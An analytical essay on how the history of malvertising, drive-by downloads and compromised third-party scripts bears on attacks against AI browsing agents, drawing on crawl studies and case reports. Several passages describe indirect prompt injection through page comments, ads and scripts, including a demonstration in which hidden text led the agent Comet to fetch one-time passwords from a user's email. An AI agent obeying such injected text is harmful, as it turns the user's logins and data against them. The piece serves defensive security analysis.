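# What the history of malvertising and drive-by downloads predicts for browsing agents

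## How a web page is assembled and who can put content on it

Malvertising is the use of online advertising to deliver malware, scams or other attacks. *Uncovering the secrets of malvertising* (Segura and Boyd, 2016) dates the word to 2007 and the practice to somewhat earlier. In its most damaging form, the ad led to a drive-by download, in which a page installs malware by exploiting a flaw in the browser or a plugin, and the visitor does nothing but load the page. The sites that carried such ads were often large and reputable. The attacker bought space on them as any advertiser does, without hacking the site.

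AI systems now load those same pages. A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types or navigates for a user. An agentic browser is a web browser with such an agent built in or added as an extension, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet or Google's Chrome with Gemini. How well the older attacks predict attacks on browsing agents depends on how many parties contribute to a single page and what the browser lets each of them do.

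### One news page, part by part

When a reader clicks a headline on an imaginary newspaper's site, news.example, the browser sends a request to the newspaper's server, and the server returns a document in HTML, the language of web pages. The document contains the text of the article and the addresses of everything else the page needs. The newspaper controls this document completely.

The browser labels the document with its origin, which is the scheme, host and port of its web address (here https, news.example and 443). Under the same-origin policy, content from one origin may not read or control content from another. If the reader has a bank account open in the next tab, a script on the newspaper's page cannot see the balance. The policy is meant to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions on honest ones, according to *Same Origin Policy*, a page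 from the W3C, the web's main standards body.

An origin is an address, and many people can publish under it. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard that defines the term, gives the example of a university that hosts every student's pages under one host name. All those students share an origin, whether or not they trust each other. Barth also explains that content within an origin differs in authority. An image is passive and has none, while an HTML document and any script inside it have the full authority of the origin. The browser tells them apart by media type, the label that marks a file as an image, a document or something else.

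The newspaper's page also loads third-party scripts, which are pieces of program code from other companies' servers. One might count visits, and another might fill the ad slots. Each script runs under the origin of the page that loads it, not that of the server it came from. When a document names a script, Barth writes, it "grants all the privileges it has" to whatever the browser finds at that address. The visit counter therefore runs as news.example and can rewrite the headline or read what a subscriber types into the login form. If its maker or an attacker later changes the code, the new code gets the same privileges.

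*Third Parties*, a chapter of the Web Almanac's 2025 survey of the web, found that at least 90% of pages load something from a third party. The median desktop page made 83 third-party requests, counting images and fonts as well as scripts, and among the thousand most popular sites the median was 129. Third parties also bring in other third parties, so the newspaper chooses only some of the companies on its page. The median chain was three deep.

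Readers' comments appear under the article. Strangers write them, but the newspaper stores them and inserts them into its own document, so they reach the browser as part of news.example. The newspaper has to make sure that whatever a commenter types stays plain text. If it fails, a commenter's code can run with the site's full authority. This is cross-site scripting, one of the web's oldest problems. If the newspaper handles comments properly, the browser only displays them, though people may still believe them or be annoyed by them.

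### How the ad gets there

The newspaper does not usually know which ad will appear. When the page loads, the advertising script offers the empty slot to an ad exchange, a marketplace that connects publishers with advertisers. The exchange holds an auction for the right to show this reader one ad, and the highest bidder typically wins. According to Segura and Boyd, this takes milliseconds, and the price ranges from a few cents to a few dollars per thousand displays. Bidders can select readers by location, age, income or operating system. An attacker whose exploit works on only one operating system can therefore find victims the same way a software company finds customers.

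The winner of the auction may be another ad network rather than an advertiser. Through ad syndication, the resale of a slot from one network to another, a network can buy the space as if it were an advertiser and then auction it again as if it were the publisher. Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues (2014) call this arbitration. In *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue*, they traced the sales behind a large collection of ads. Some slots went through as many as 15 auctions before a benign ad filled them, and as many as 30 before a malicious one did. Only 2% of the malicious ads had passed through more than 15 auctions, but in those chains the last rounds typically took place among networks that the researchers had already found serving malicious ads. A newspaper that signs a contract with one respected network therefore can't be sure who will supply the ad.

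Sellers of ad space also don't always know who is buying. Segura and Boyd describe attackers who open a new account or pose as a known brand's agency, run harmless ads until they look like ordinary customers, and then switch to malicious ones. An advertiser who gets caught can start again under another name.

The ad usually arrives in an iframe, a page embedded inside another page. If the iframe's content has a different origin from the newspaper's page, the same-origin policy stops the ad's code from reading the article or the login form. The ad therefore has much less access than the visit counter, even though the newspaper may know equally little about both.

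Sites have applied this protection unevenly. Zarras and colleagues point out that a framed ad could still send the whole browser tab to another address. The iframe's sandbox attribute prevents this, but none of the sites they crawled used it. Adalytics, an advertising research firm, found a bigger gap in February 2021 when it checked 1,325 popular sites that showed Google display ads. On 70.6% of them, at least some ads loaded in unrestricted frames with the same origin as the surrounding page, which gave those ads the page's own privileges. The check covered only one ad network and the sites' landing pages, and it is more than five years old, so it may not describe current practice. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that an iframe isolates an ad from the page.

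### From an ad to an infected computer

Even a well-isolated ad is code running on the reader's machine. The same-origin policy keeps that code away from other sites' data, but only if the browser works correctly. In a drive-by download, the code exploits a flaw in the browser, or in a plugin such as Flash or Java, to install a program. Zarras and colleagues note that the victim may never have used the plugin or known it was there.

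Attackers did not need to find such flaws themselves because they could use an exploit kit, a packaged service that tests a visitor's browser for known flaws and uses one to install malware. The ad only had to send the browser to the kit. The visitor did not have to click, although 60% of people in a survey cited by Segura and Boyd thought a click was necessary. Many attackers also used cloaking, the practice of showing harmless content to reviewers and scanners and hostile content to chosen visitors. Their ads checked for signs of a security researcher's computer and displayed an ordinary banner if they found any.

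Browser makers responded partly by containing the damage. A sandbox limits what code can do to the rest of the computer. Site isolation goes further and runs each website in its own operating-system process, so that a compromised page cannot read another site's data.

Some malicious ads exploited the visitor's judgment rather than a software flaw. They displayed a warning that a video player was out of date and offered an "update" that was really malware. Zarras and colleagues call these deceptive downloads.

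### The same page, loaded by an agent

If the reader now asks a browsing agent to summarise the article, other software has to turn the page into input for the language model at the centre of the agent. That software may extract the text, pass on the page's structure (a tree of headings, links, buttons and form fields), or take a screenshot. Some agents combine these methods.

The page content an agent receives can include much more than the reader sees. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers. All of them gave the agent text from beyond the visible part of the page, and some also included hidden elements or the contents of iframes from other origins, where the ads are. The agent also generally gets the logged-in version of the page, including any personal details it shows.

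All this joins what *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the interaction history, which consists of the user's instructions, the agent's observations of pages and its own earlier responses. A language model predicts how a sequence of text should continue, and it receives instructions and data in the same sequence. Developers can mark where the page's text begins and train the model to disregard commands after that point. But the marks are also part of the sequence, and respecting them is a learned tendency that nothing enforces the way a browser enforces the same-origin policy.

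*AI Injection Attacks* (Lawrence, 2025), a post by a Microsoft security specialist, compares this problem to an older one in ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. Attackers could supply data that the machine then ran as a program, until processors gained a feature for marking regions of memory as data only. Cross-site scripting is the same mistake in a web page. Lawrence is unsure whether a language model could separate instructions from data in an equivalent way, and notes that the common designs do not.

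Indirect prompt injection is text placed in content that an AI system reads, which the system then follows as if its user had written it. In a browser, a third-party script on the newspaper's page has the site's full powers, a properly framed ad has few, and a comment has none. These differences don't protect an agent, because an injection requires only text, and all three can supply it. Wang and colleagues say that injected text acts as a "script" for the agent, and they count both a page's owner and someone who can only post a comment on it among the possible attackers. The newspaper should still remove all code from comments, but doing so doesn't prevent this attack. If the agent works from screenshots, even words inside an image might be enough.

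Sites serve untrusted material in forms that carry no authority. Barth warned designers that giving those forms authority through a new feature can make existing sites unsafe, even if the sites themselves don't change. An agent that follows instructions in comments is such a feature.

*Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports that the security team at the browser company Brave placed invisible text on a web page and had the agent Comet summarise the page. Comet then acted on other sites, including fetching one-time passwords from the user's email. The demonstration did not depend on malware or a broken browser.

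The same-origin policy did not prevent this because it governs what scripts do. Wang and colleagues state that a person who copies a number from one tab and pastes it into another does not violate the policy, because the person has authorised the transfer. An agent can similarly carry information between sites by reading one page and typing into the next. No script crosses the boundary, so the browser has nothing to block. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security research company Trail of Bits, therefore recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents.

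### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no permission to alter that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead and let it overwrite the billing data.

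Hardy argues that the code for writing the output was correct, and that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and could not keep them apart. Tymshare first let the compiler declare which authority it was using for each request, but this became unwieldy as more kinds of authority appeared. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not direct it to the billing records because the customer would have no capability for them.

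A browsing agent fits the description of a confused deputy well, because it has the user's logins and takes in text from strangers. Lawrence uses the term for a hijacked agent, and so does some of the research that *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reviews before testing whether text on a page can lead an agent to approve access that its task never mentioned. Tymshare's compiler used the file name exactly as the customer gave it, so a programmer could at least tell which request came from whom. An agent, however, bases its actions on everything it has read, and it may be impossible to tell whether a particular click derives from the user's request or from a comment on the page.

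Hardy's remedy works even if the deputy can still be confused, because a program that cannot reach the billing file cannot overwrite it, whatever anyone tells it. But an agent is useful largely because of what it can reach. Lawrence points out that an agent confined to an isolated machine, without the user's data or accounts, could do little damage if hijacked. It also could not book a restaurant and email the invitation.

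The defences that browsers and advertising networks built over two decades differ in how well they would protect a browsing agent from prompt injection. Fixing a browser flaw stops the code that exploits it, but an injected comment contains no such code, and an agent that obeys the comment uses only the browser's ordinary functions. A limit on which accounts a program can reach would apply whatever caused the program to go wrong. Ad vetting and blocklists can in principle keep any hostile content away from the visitor, provided that someone recognises it. Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's blocklist, thinks it very unlikely that today's systems would recognise a site carrying a prompt injection, and adds that reputable sites carry strangers' comments and ads anyway. So the question for each defence that reduced malvertising and drive-by downloads is whether it worked by stopping hostile code,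 or whether it would also restrain an agent that is already following hostile text.

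## What crawls found about infected ads and sites, 2007 to 2014

To judge whether a defence worked, it helps to know how often ordinary pages attacked their visitors and how the attacks got there. Most of the evidence comes from crawls, in which a program opens many web pages and records what each one does. Google was well placed to run crawls because it already kept copies of most of the web for its search engine.

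*The Ghost In The Browser* (Provos, McNamee and colleagues, 2007) covers Google's first twelve months of searching for drive-by downloads, starting in March 2006. The researchers used simple rules to narrow several billion stored pages to a few million suspicious ones. They opened about 4.5 million addresses in Internet Explorer, and about 450,000 of them, or a tenth, installed malware on the test computer. Another 700,000 looked malicious, but the researchers were less certain about those. They mostly tested pages that already looked bad, so a tenth is not an estimate for the web as a whole.

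"The Ghost in the Browser" (2007) describes four ways for an attacker to get an exploit onto someone else's page: breaking into the web server, posting code on a site that publishes users' contributions, placing an ad, or controlling a third-party widget such as a visitor counter. It gives examples of each but does not estimate what share of infections came from each, because an infected page often looks the same however the attacker got in.

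In one example, a free visitor counter that a website had used since 2002 began attacking visitors in 2006, although the website's owner had changed nothing. In another, attackers used automated scripts to put thousands of hostile posts on message boards that failed to remove code from what users typed. The crawl could detect these posts only because they contained code that did something to the browser. A post with misleading text and no code would have counted as harmless, so we can't learn from crawls of this kind how much text capable of misdirecting a browsing agent was already on the web.

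Some site owners took part knowingly. One service paid them $7 for every 10,000 visitors they exposed to a hostile iframe. That is 70 cents per thousand, within the range that ordinary advertisers pay to display an ad.

### Opening 66.5 million addresses

The larger study, *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2008), followed a year later and covered January to October 2007. It examined pages in two stages because opening every one in a real browser would have taken far too much computing power.

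In the first stage, software scored about a billion stored pages a day for signs of an attack, such as an iframe in an odd place or deliberately scrambled code. The researchers set the cut-off so that about one harmless page in a thousand passed to the second stage. At that setting, the software caught roughly 60% of the malicious pages and produced about a million candidates a day. The researchers also regularly added several hundred thousand addresses drawn at random from popular pages and from Google's whole index, as well as addresses that users had reported.

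In the second stage, the system opened each candidate in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it could restore to a clean state afterwards. The machine ran Windows and a version of Internet Explorer without the security updates that fix known flaws. For about two minutes, without clicking on anything, the system watched for new programs starting and for changes to files and settings. It labelled an address malicious only if it saw such changes and at least one antivirus product flagged something the page had sent. If it saw changes but no antivirus product flagged anything, it labelled the address "suspicious".

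Of about 66.5 million addresses, 3.4 million were malicious and nearly as many others were suspicious. The malicious addresses belonged to about 181,700 sites. Most of these sites sent the browser to one of about 9,300 distribution sites that stored the malware, so an attacker could update the malware there without changing the sites that victims visited.

The study's search figures are closer to what an ordinary person would have encountered. On average, about 1.3% of Google searches returned at least one malicious address. Among the million addresses that appeared most often in search results, about 6,000, or 0.6%, belonged to sites that had been malicious at some point in the ten months. They were spread evenly through the ranking, and the highest ranked 1,588th. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the first covers a whole page of results at the time of a search, while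 the second counts individual addresses, including those whose sites were malicious for only a day.

Avoiding disreputable sites helped only a little. In a random sample of addresses, about 0.24% of adult pages were malicious, the highest rate of any category, while the lowest rate was 0.018%. But the other categories had so many more pages that most malicious pages were about ordinary subjects. Poor maintenance probably explains many of these infections. Of the infecting sites that ran Apache, a common web server program, 38% reported an outdated version with known flaws. The study gives no matching figure for uninfected sites, so it's hard to say how much the old software raised the risk.

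### Why 2% of sites became 12% of results

The researchers reconstructed the path from each infecting site to the malware and checked whether it passed through any of 2,000 known ad networks. The 2008 paper's section *Drive-by Downloads via Ads* reports that on average only 2% of the infecting sites delivered malware through ads. The share rose to 12% when the researchers weighted each site by how often it appeared in Google's search results.

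The two percentages imply that the average site with infected ads appeared in search results nearly seven times as often as the average site infected some other way. For example, if 98 of 100 infecting sites attacked by other routes and each appeared 100 times, they would have 9,800 appearances in total. The two sites that attacked through ads would then need about 1,340 appearances between them, or 670 each, to account for 12% of all appearances.

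Provos and his co-authors attribute this to the popularity of the sites where ads run. A popular site is harder to break into, as Zarras and colleagues point out, but an attacker with a malicious ad does not have to break in. A count of infected sites understates the danger from ads because it gives a newspaper the same weight as an abandoned hobby page.

Even after weighting, 88% of the exposure came by other routes. The 12% is a share of the results that led to infecting sites, not of all results. Combined with the 1.3% figure, it suggests that very roughly one search in 600 returned a site with infected ads. Search results are also only a stand-in for visits, and they leave out the many people who go straight to a newspaper's home page. The method would also have missed any ad network not on the list of 2,000.

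Attacks through ads came in sudden, short spikes because an ad network can put one ad on thousands of sites almost at once, then remove it from all of them together when someone catches it. Infections on hacked sites lasted longer because each owner had to find and repair the damage separately. Hostile comments aimed at browsing agents would probably last longer too, since no central company could remove them.

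### Longer chains, and who was in them

Infected ads were often resold. Of the sites that delivered malware through ads, 75% did so through more than one level of syndication. In half the cases, the browser followed more than six redirections before it received the malware. One Dutch radio station showed a banner from a German advertising site, which sent the browser to a large American company, then to two advertisers in the Netherlands, and finally to servers in Austria that installed the malware. The first companies in the chain probably didn't know what happened at the end. Provos and colleagues had already warned in their 2007 paper that a site's trust in its ad network does not extend to the companies further down the chain.

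The researchers found only 55 networks in the paths where resale had occurred. *Drive-by Downloads via Ads* reports that five of them appeared in about 75% of the delivery trees, the reconstructed routes from infecting sites to malware. One of the five usually came near the start of the route, and three often came in the middle. The fifth delivered the malware itself in almost half of its incidents, for example as a browser toolbar. A large network will appear on many malicious routes simply because it handles so many ads, so these figures don't show that all five were negligent. Provos and colleagues gave ad volume as the explanation for the network they saw most often.

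For *Knowing Your Enemy* (2012), Li, Zhang and colleagues crawled the home pages of the 90,000 most popular websites between June and September 2011. They returned to each page every three days and reloaded it three times per visit to see different ads. About 53,100 of the pages had ads. The team checked every web address involved in delivering the ads with two scanners, Google Safe Browsing and Microsoft Forefront, which together identified 286 home pages with malicious advertising.

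The malicious routes were 8.11 addresses long on average, compared with 3.59 for ad routes in general. Some of that difference comes from click-fraud routes, which averaged 12.61 addresses. In click fraud, hidden code makes a visitor's browser "click" on ads so that advertisers pay for the traffic. Routes to drive-by downloads averaged 6.94, still nearly twice the general figure. About 64% of the malicious routes involved more than one ad network. DoubleClick, Google's ad exchange, was on 101 of them, but it connected directly to a malicious address on only eight.

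Besides resale, the malicious routes were longer because attackers added redirecting servers of their own. On 15.5% of these routes, three addresses in a row had no recognisable role in advertising, compared with 0.23% of other routes. Attackers may therefore have set up some of the six redirections in the earlier Google study, so there may have been fewer than six sales.

Li and colleagues used these patterns to build a detector called MadTracer. It examined three neighbouring addresses at a time, checking their roles in advertising, how popular they were, how long they were registered for and whether their names looked suspicious. When the researchers applied the same features to single addresses, more than 85% of the routes they flagged were false alarms, compared with about 5% for groups of three. A new, little-known domain often belongs to a legitimate small company, but several in a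 row at the end of an ad route are much more suspicious.

MadTracer flagged 617 home pages between June and October 2011, slightly more than 1% of the pages with ads. About a tenth of the flagged pages were false alarms. The total also includes click fraud, which costs the advertiser money but does little to the visitor beyond slowing the browser. The share of popular home pages whose ads endangered visitors was therefore somewhat lower than 1%, at least for attacks the crawler could detect.

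### Malicious ads followed the traffic

Zarras and colleagues counted ads instead of sites. Their crawler visited each site once a day for three months, reloaded it five times and collected 673,596 different ads. The sites included the 10,000 most popular and 10,000 least popular in a ranking of a million, and 20,000 chosen at random from the same ranking. The researchers recorded 6,601 incidents, or about 1% of the ads. The crawl also included pages that an antivirus company had previously seen behaving maliciously, which may have raised that figure.

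The 10,000 most popular sites showed 76.6% of all ads and 82.3% of the malicious ones, while the 10,000 least popular showed 11.6% of all ads and 6.2% of the malicious ones. An ad on one of the most popular sites was therefore about twice as likely to be malicious as an ad on one of the least popular. Zarras and colleagues conclude that attackers did not care which sites carried their ads so long as they reached many people. That is broadly right, though if anything attackers seem to have mildly preferred well-known sites, or the networks that served those sites let more malicious ads through. News and entertainment sites made up 29% of the sites with malicious ads, and adult sites less than 10%.

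The share of ads that were malicious varied far more between ad networks than between sites. For some networks, it was more than a third. Most of these networks were small, and the researchers thought that larger ones generally filtered better. One exception handled almost 3% of all the ads in the study and a significant number of the malicious ones.

This uneven filtering helps explain why the longest resale chains ended in malicious ads. Zarras and colleagues suggest that smaller, less reputable exchanges enter the bidding only after larger ones fail to fill a slot. They also saw the same networks buy and sell a single slot several times. Publishers relied on the networks to keep bad ads out and did not sandbox the ad frames, although sites later adopted such limits.

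Limiting a browsing agent to a list of approved, well-known sites would have excluded most of the hacked pages in Google's data, but kept the sites that showed most of the malicious ads.

### Exposure and infection

None of these crawls measured how many people's computers became infected. Google's researchers ran an unpatched browser on their test machines to trigger as many attacks as possible, but a visitor with an updated browser could have loaded the same page without harm. In discussing an attack through Yahoo's ads, Zarras and colleagues cite a typical infection rate of 9% among exposed visitors.

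Software updates explain much of that gap between exposure and infection. It's not clear that browsing agents have an equivalent, since their resistance to injected text comes only from training. The corresponding number for agents is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which an agent did what the attacker wanted. Without it, a count of hostile pages would be as poor a measure of hijacked agents as Google's 3.4 million addresses are of infected computers.

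The crawls also missed attacks, largely because of cloaking. Ballard and Provos (2011), writing for Google's security team, reported that more and more malicious sites identified Google's scanners by their network addresses and sent them harmless pages. Google responded by making some of its scans look like regular visitors. *Trends in Circumventing Web-Malware Detection* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2011) reports that Google caught 7.21% of the sites it detected in 2007 and 2008 only because they loaded content from a domain already known to spread malware. Its other tests found nothing wrong with them. By 2010 the share was 48.5%. Part of the rise came from Google getting better at spotting cloaking, so it doesn't measure exactly how fast cloaking grew.

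Attackers also chose victims by browser. When Li and colleagues revisited 126 infected home pages with different browsers, 95 attacked Internet Explorer, while 57 showed nothing malicious to Firefox. Zarras and colleagues crawled with Firefox, so they may have undercounted. In one fake antivirus campaign, which reached 65 home pages over two months in 2011, the malicious ad network never sent visitors from the same IP address to the scam twice, so a researcher who reloaded the page to study the attack would have found an ordinary ad.

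Errors in the blocklists and antivirus products could also make the counts too high or too low. In the study by Zarras and colleagues, 4,794 of the 6,601 incidents came from blocklists. The evidence against these ads was the bad reputation of the domain that served them, not an observed attack. Because such lists often include innocent domains, the researchers counted a domain only if it was on more than five of the 49 lists they consulted. Only 99 incidents rested on a malicious program or Flash file.

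Missed attacks were at least as serious a problem. In tests by Provos and colleagues, the best of three antivirus products detected an average of 70% of the suspected malware. Li and colleagues report that Forefront detected 89 infected home pages and Safe Browsing 199, 286 in total, so the two scanners overlapped on only two pages. Safe Browsing also took an average of 10.5 days longer than MadTracer to report the routes that both eventually caught. Malicious domains in the study's first months stayed active for about three days on average, so a warning that late would often have come after the attackers had moved on.

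## Case reports of ads, scripts and hacked sites used against visitors

A crawler can record an attack from a newspaper's page, but its data usually doesn't show who at the newspaper or its ad network made the mistake that allowed it. That evidence comes from case reports, in which investigators, journalists or victims trace a single attack to learn whom the attacker fooled and how.

### A familiar advertiser at the New York Times

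In September 2009, someone posing as the internet telephone company Vonage bought ad space on the New York Times website. According to the newspaper's account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *NYTimes.com Delivered Malware Through Rogue Ad Server* (2009), the buyer first ran what looked like real Vonage ads. The ads then changed into fake virus warnings, possibly late on a Friday.

Vonage had advertised on the site before, and the Times thought the new campaign came straight from the company, so it let the buyer use an outside firm to deliver the ads without vetting it. Whoever controls the server that delivers the ads can swap one for another at any time. The newspaper's approval of the first ads therefore didn't guarantee what readers would see on Saturday.

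SC Media, a security trade publication, reports that an outside vendor handled about half of the ads on the Times website and that the newspaper did not review those itself. The Times seems to have treated the Vonage campaign as a direct sale to a known customer, which should have been safer than an ad from the vendor.

*NY Times Should Report on NY Times Ad Malware*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives one reader's account of the attack. A fake antivirus window pretended to scan the computer, reported viruses and offered a free program to remove them. The reader recognised the trick and clicked on nothing. Because the pop-ups were so conspicuous, the attack lasted only about a weekend before the Times publicly warned its readers. It also said it would stop letting advertisers use unfamiliar vendors.

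Updating the browser would not have protected anyone who believed the warning, and a browsing agent that read the page would see the same warning.

### Yahoo and the 27,000 infections an hour

At the end of 2013, malicious ads served by Yahoo sent visitors' browsers to an exploit kit called Magnitude, which used flaws in Java to install several kinds of malware, including programs that steal banking details. The attack did not depend on persuading visitors of anything. ITWeb reports that the ads got past Yahoo's filters and appeared on Yahoo Mail pages, mainly to Windows users in Europe.

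The Dutch security company Fox-IT (2014) found the attack while investigating infected computers that had visited yahoo.com. It traced the earliest signs to 30 December but noted other reports of an earlier start. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Yahoo Has Been Serving Malware To Its Users*, Fox-IT added on 3 January that traffic to the exploit kit had fallen sharply and that Yahoo seemed to be fixing the problem. The known attack therefore lasted about four days.

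The best-known number from the case, 27,000 infections an hour, is Fox-IT's estimate rather than a count. The company estimated from a sample of traffic that the malicious site received about 300,000 visits an hour, then multiplied by a "typical" infection rate of 9%. If the true rate had been 3%, there would have been 9,000 infections an hour. Zarras and colleagues quote the same 9% when they discuss this attack, so their figure is probably not independent evidence for that rate.

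Later reports made the estimate sound firmer. Fox-IT wrote that its assumptions "would result in" 27,000 infections an hour, while Technology Decisions' *Yahoo! ad malware attack worse than thought* gave that figure as an estimate of how many users "were infected". iTnews' *Yahoo.com ads expose thousands to malware* described the 300,000 hourly visits as visits to Yahoo's website rather than to the attackers' site. Multiplying the hourly infection figure by four days gives about 2.6 million infections, but that total isn't based on a measured infection rate.

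Cisco examined a wider group of malicious domains connected to the Yahoo attack and found that they usually sent visitors to a pay-per-click advertising scheme, not an exploit kit. Many of the domains had been in use before the attack, and Cisco still saw activity on 9 January. Yahoo could remove the ads from its own pages, but the people behind them kept their servers and could look for traffic elsewhere.

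### Zirconium's 28 advertising agencies

The fake Vonage buyer relied on a real company's reputation, while a group that the ad security company Confiant named Zirconium invented its own companies. Confiant's *Uncovering 2017's Largest Malvertising Operation* (2018) reports that the group created and ran 28 fake ad agencies and bought an estimated one billion ad views during 2017.

The group invented employees for its agencies, with fake profiles on LinkedIn and other social networks that it used to make contacts and promote its ads (Enterprise Times, 2018). It used these profiles to build business relationships with 16 ad platforms, according to AdGuard's *Fake ad consortium generated 1 billion malvertising impressions last year*. The platforms' checks on new customers evidently did not reveal that the agencies were fronts. Because there were 28 agencies, a platform that banned one could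 presumably still be selling to others.

Visitors saw fake software updates and technical support scams, in which a pop-up warns of trouble with the computer and offers a phone number or a download. Confiant discusses the operation under forced redirects, where an ad sends the browser to another page without a click. If that happened to a browsing agent during a task, the agent would be reading a scammer's page it had not chosen to visit.

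Confiant estimated that in a single week Zirconium reached 62% of websites that carry ads. It based this on one test week in December 2017, when it found Zirconium on about 370 of 600 sites. The count apparently includes any site where a Zirconium ad appeared during the week, so it doesn't measure the share of visits or ads that were malicious. Li and colleagues' crawl flagged about 1% of home pages with ads, but a crawl like theirs can easily miss a campaign that shows its ads to a small fraction of visitors. The two results therefore don't show that malvertising became sixty times more common.

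The billion ad views likewise produced fewer than a billion victims, because many must have gone to the same people repeatedly or to people who closed the window. The views averaged about 2.7 million a day.

Mangin, of Confiant, blamed the companies that buy ad space on advertisers' behalf. In an article reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, he said there was a clear indication that these companies did not properly vet customers "who come in and offer the money". Confiant sells protection against malicious ads, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the fact that 28 fake agencies did business for a year is fairly good evidence for it. In the same article, malvertising researcher Segura said it was disconcerting that fake agencies and cloaking were still a big problem for the industry.

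### Polyfill: the script that changed hands

Website owners loaded a script from polyfill.io to help their pages work in old browsers. A polyfill is code that supplies a feature the browser lacks. The Financial Times originally developed the service, which later became a separate project. Willison (2024) explains in *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* that so many sites relied on a single host because the service detected each visitor's browser and sent only the code it needed. This also made the script hard to check, since a site owner could not simply compare it with one approved copy.

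In February 2024, a Chinese company called Funnull acquired the polyfill.io domain and the project's GitHub account. Andrew Betts, who created the service, publicly urged everyone to remove it from their sites. *More than 100K sites impacted by Polyfill supply chain attack* reports that Betts had never owned the domain and had no influence over the sale.

The sites' pages kept loading the script from the same address after the sale, so Funnull did not need to deceive the owners or break into their servers. Many owners probably never heard that the domain had been sold.

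By June, the script was redirecting some visitors to scams and betting sites. cside's *The Polyfill[.]io web supply chain attack* reports that it did this only on mobile devices and was built to evade researchers. Site owners still noticed strange behaviour and complained, according to SecurityWeek. On 25 June, about four months after Betts's warning, the security companies Sansec and cside confirmed the attack.

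Several companies then acted within days. ITPro reports that Google had already begun blocking adverts for affected sites. Namecheap, the registrar, had taken action against the domain by 27 June, according to AgID (2024), an Italian government agency that was telling public bodies to remove the script. Cutting off the domain also protected visitors to sites whose owners had done nothing. The US government imposed sanctions on Funnull and its administrator in May 2025.

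Most early reports said the attack affected more than 100,000 sites. According to cside, that number was the maximum a code search tool displayed by default, and the real total was over 490,000. cside has a product to sell and says it was the first to report the larger number, but a search limit would plausibly explain such a round figure. Both numbers are counts of sites that loaded the script, not of visitors it redirected. Those visitors could be a small share of the sites' traffic because the code ignored desktop computers.

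The script was used for scams on mobile phones, but it could also have rewritten the text of any page that loaded it. An attacker targeting browsing agents could have put instructions for them on hundreds of thousands of sites without hacking the sites themselves.

### Eight years of fake browser updates

SocGholish is malware that criminals have spread through hacked websites since at least 2018, when the security company Proofpoint began tracking the group behind it. Visitors to these sites might see a notice, apparently from the maker of Chrome, Firefox or Edge, that their browser is out of date. Clicking it downloads malware. Proofpoint reports that the group, which it calls TA569, used the same lure for more than five years and that other criminals copied it.

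SocGholish depends on trust that the infected site's owner has earned. Malwarebytes' *Nearly 15,000 infected websites cleaned in SocGholish crackdown* mentions restaurants and car garages among the infected sites. People had good reason to visit these sites, and filters that rely on a domain's reputation were unlikely to block them.

The group usually broke into sites itself, but also received visitors from partners, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits SocGholish* (2026). In one case it tampered with a script from a media company that supplied video and advertising to news publishers. HotHardware's *SocGholish Malware Campaign Infiltrates Major News Sites To Infect PCs* reports that more than 250 newspaper sites had loaded the script. Proofpoint, which found the attack, said only the media company knew the full number. Like the sites that used Polyfill, the newspapers relied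 on another company's script that had become malicious, although here an intruder had altered it without its owner's consent.

A fake update could expose the visitor's employer to ransomware. Trend Micro's *SocGholish’s Intrusion Techniques Facilitate Distribution of RansomHub Ransomware* traced SocGholish infections that led to RansomHub, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. At the start of 2025, Trend Micro detected SocGholish most often in the United States, and government organisations were among the most affected.

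On 18 June 2026, police from the Netherlands, Canada, the United States and Germany announced that they had taken down 106 of the operation's servers and domains and cleaned 14,971 infected sites, all running WordPress, a popular program for publishing websites. Dutch police used their legal hacking powers to remove the malware and the attackers' hidden access from the sites, then told the owners to update WordPress and change their passwords. The clean-up took an international police operation because no single company could remove the malware from all the sites.

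The figure of 14,971 is a count of sites, but they may not all have been infected at the same time. Shadowserver's *CRITICAL* (2026), a data set that the nonprofit security group shared after the takedown, covers three years of sites that Shadowserver believes the operation used. The coverage also reported that investigators found exposed logins for about 1.4 million WordPress sites, but this doesn't show that the sites were infected. Help Net Security also reports an opinion rather than a measurement, quoting researchers who say their community believes the group behind the operation "could have controlled a million sites" over its history.

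Someone who asks a browsing agent to book a table may send it to one of these restaurants' websites. An agent that cannot download or run files would be safe from the fake update, but it would still be reading a page that a criminal can edit.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

SocGholish's operators had to gain access to each site, often one with outdated software or a weak password. For several days in October 2026, it seemed that attackers could take over a large part of the web with a single technique.

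About 70% of websites, including those that run WordPress, use the programming language PHP. *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) quotes a BBC correspondent as saying that researchers had suspected a flaw in PHP since 2024 but could not work out how to exploit it until they used OpenAI's models. Their work uncovered two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Details reportedly leaked before the fix was ready.

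*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Malwarebytes warning that attackers might go on to steal a site's data, alter its content or leave themselves a way back in. Altered content puts visitors at risk because an attacker can add a fake update, a hostile script or text meant for a browsing agent.

Some publishers took their websites offline rather than leave them vulnerable. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, reports that Nintendo and several governments took services offline before the fix came out on 21 October. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the major sites affected.

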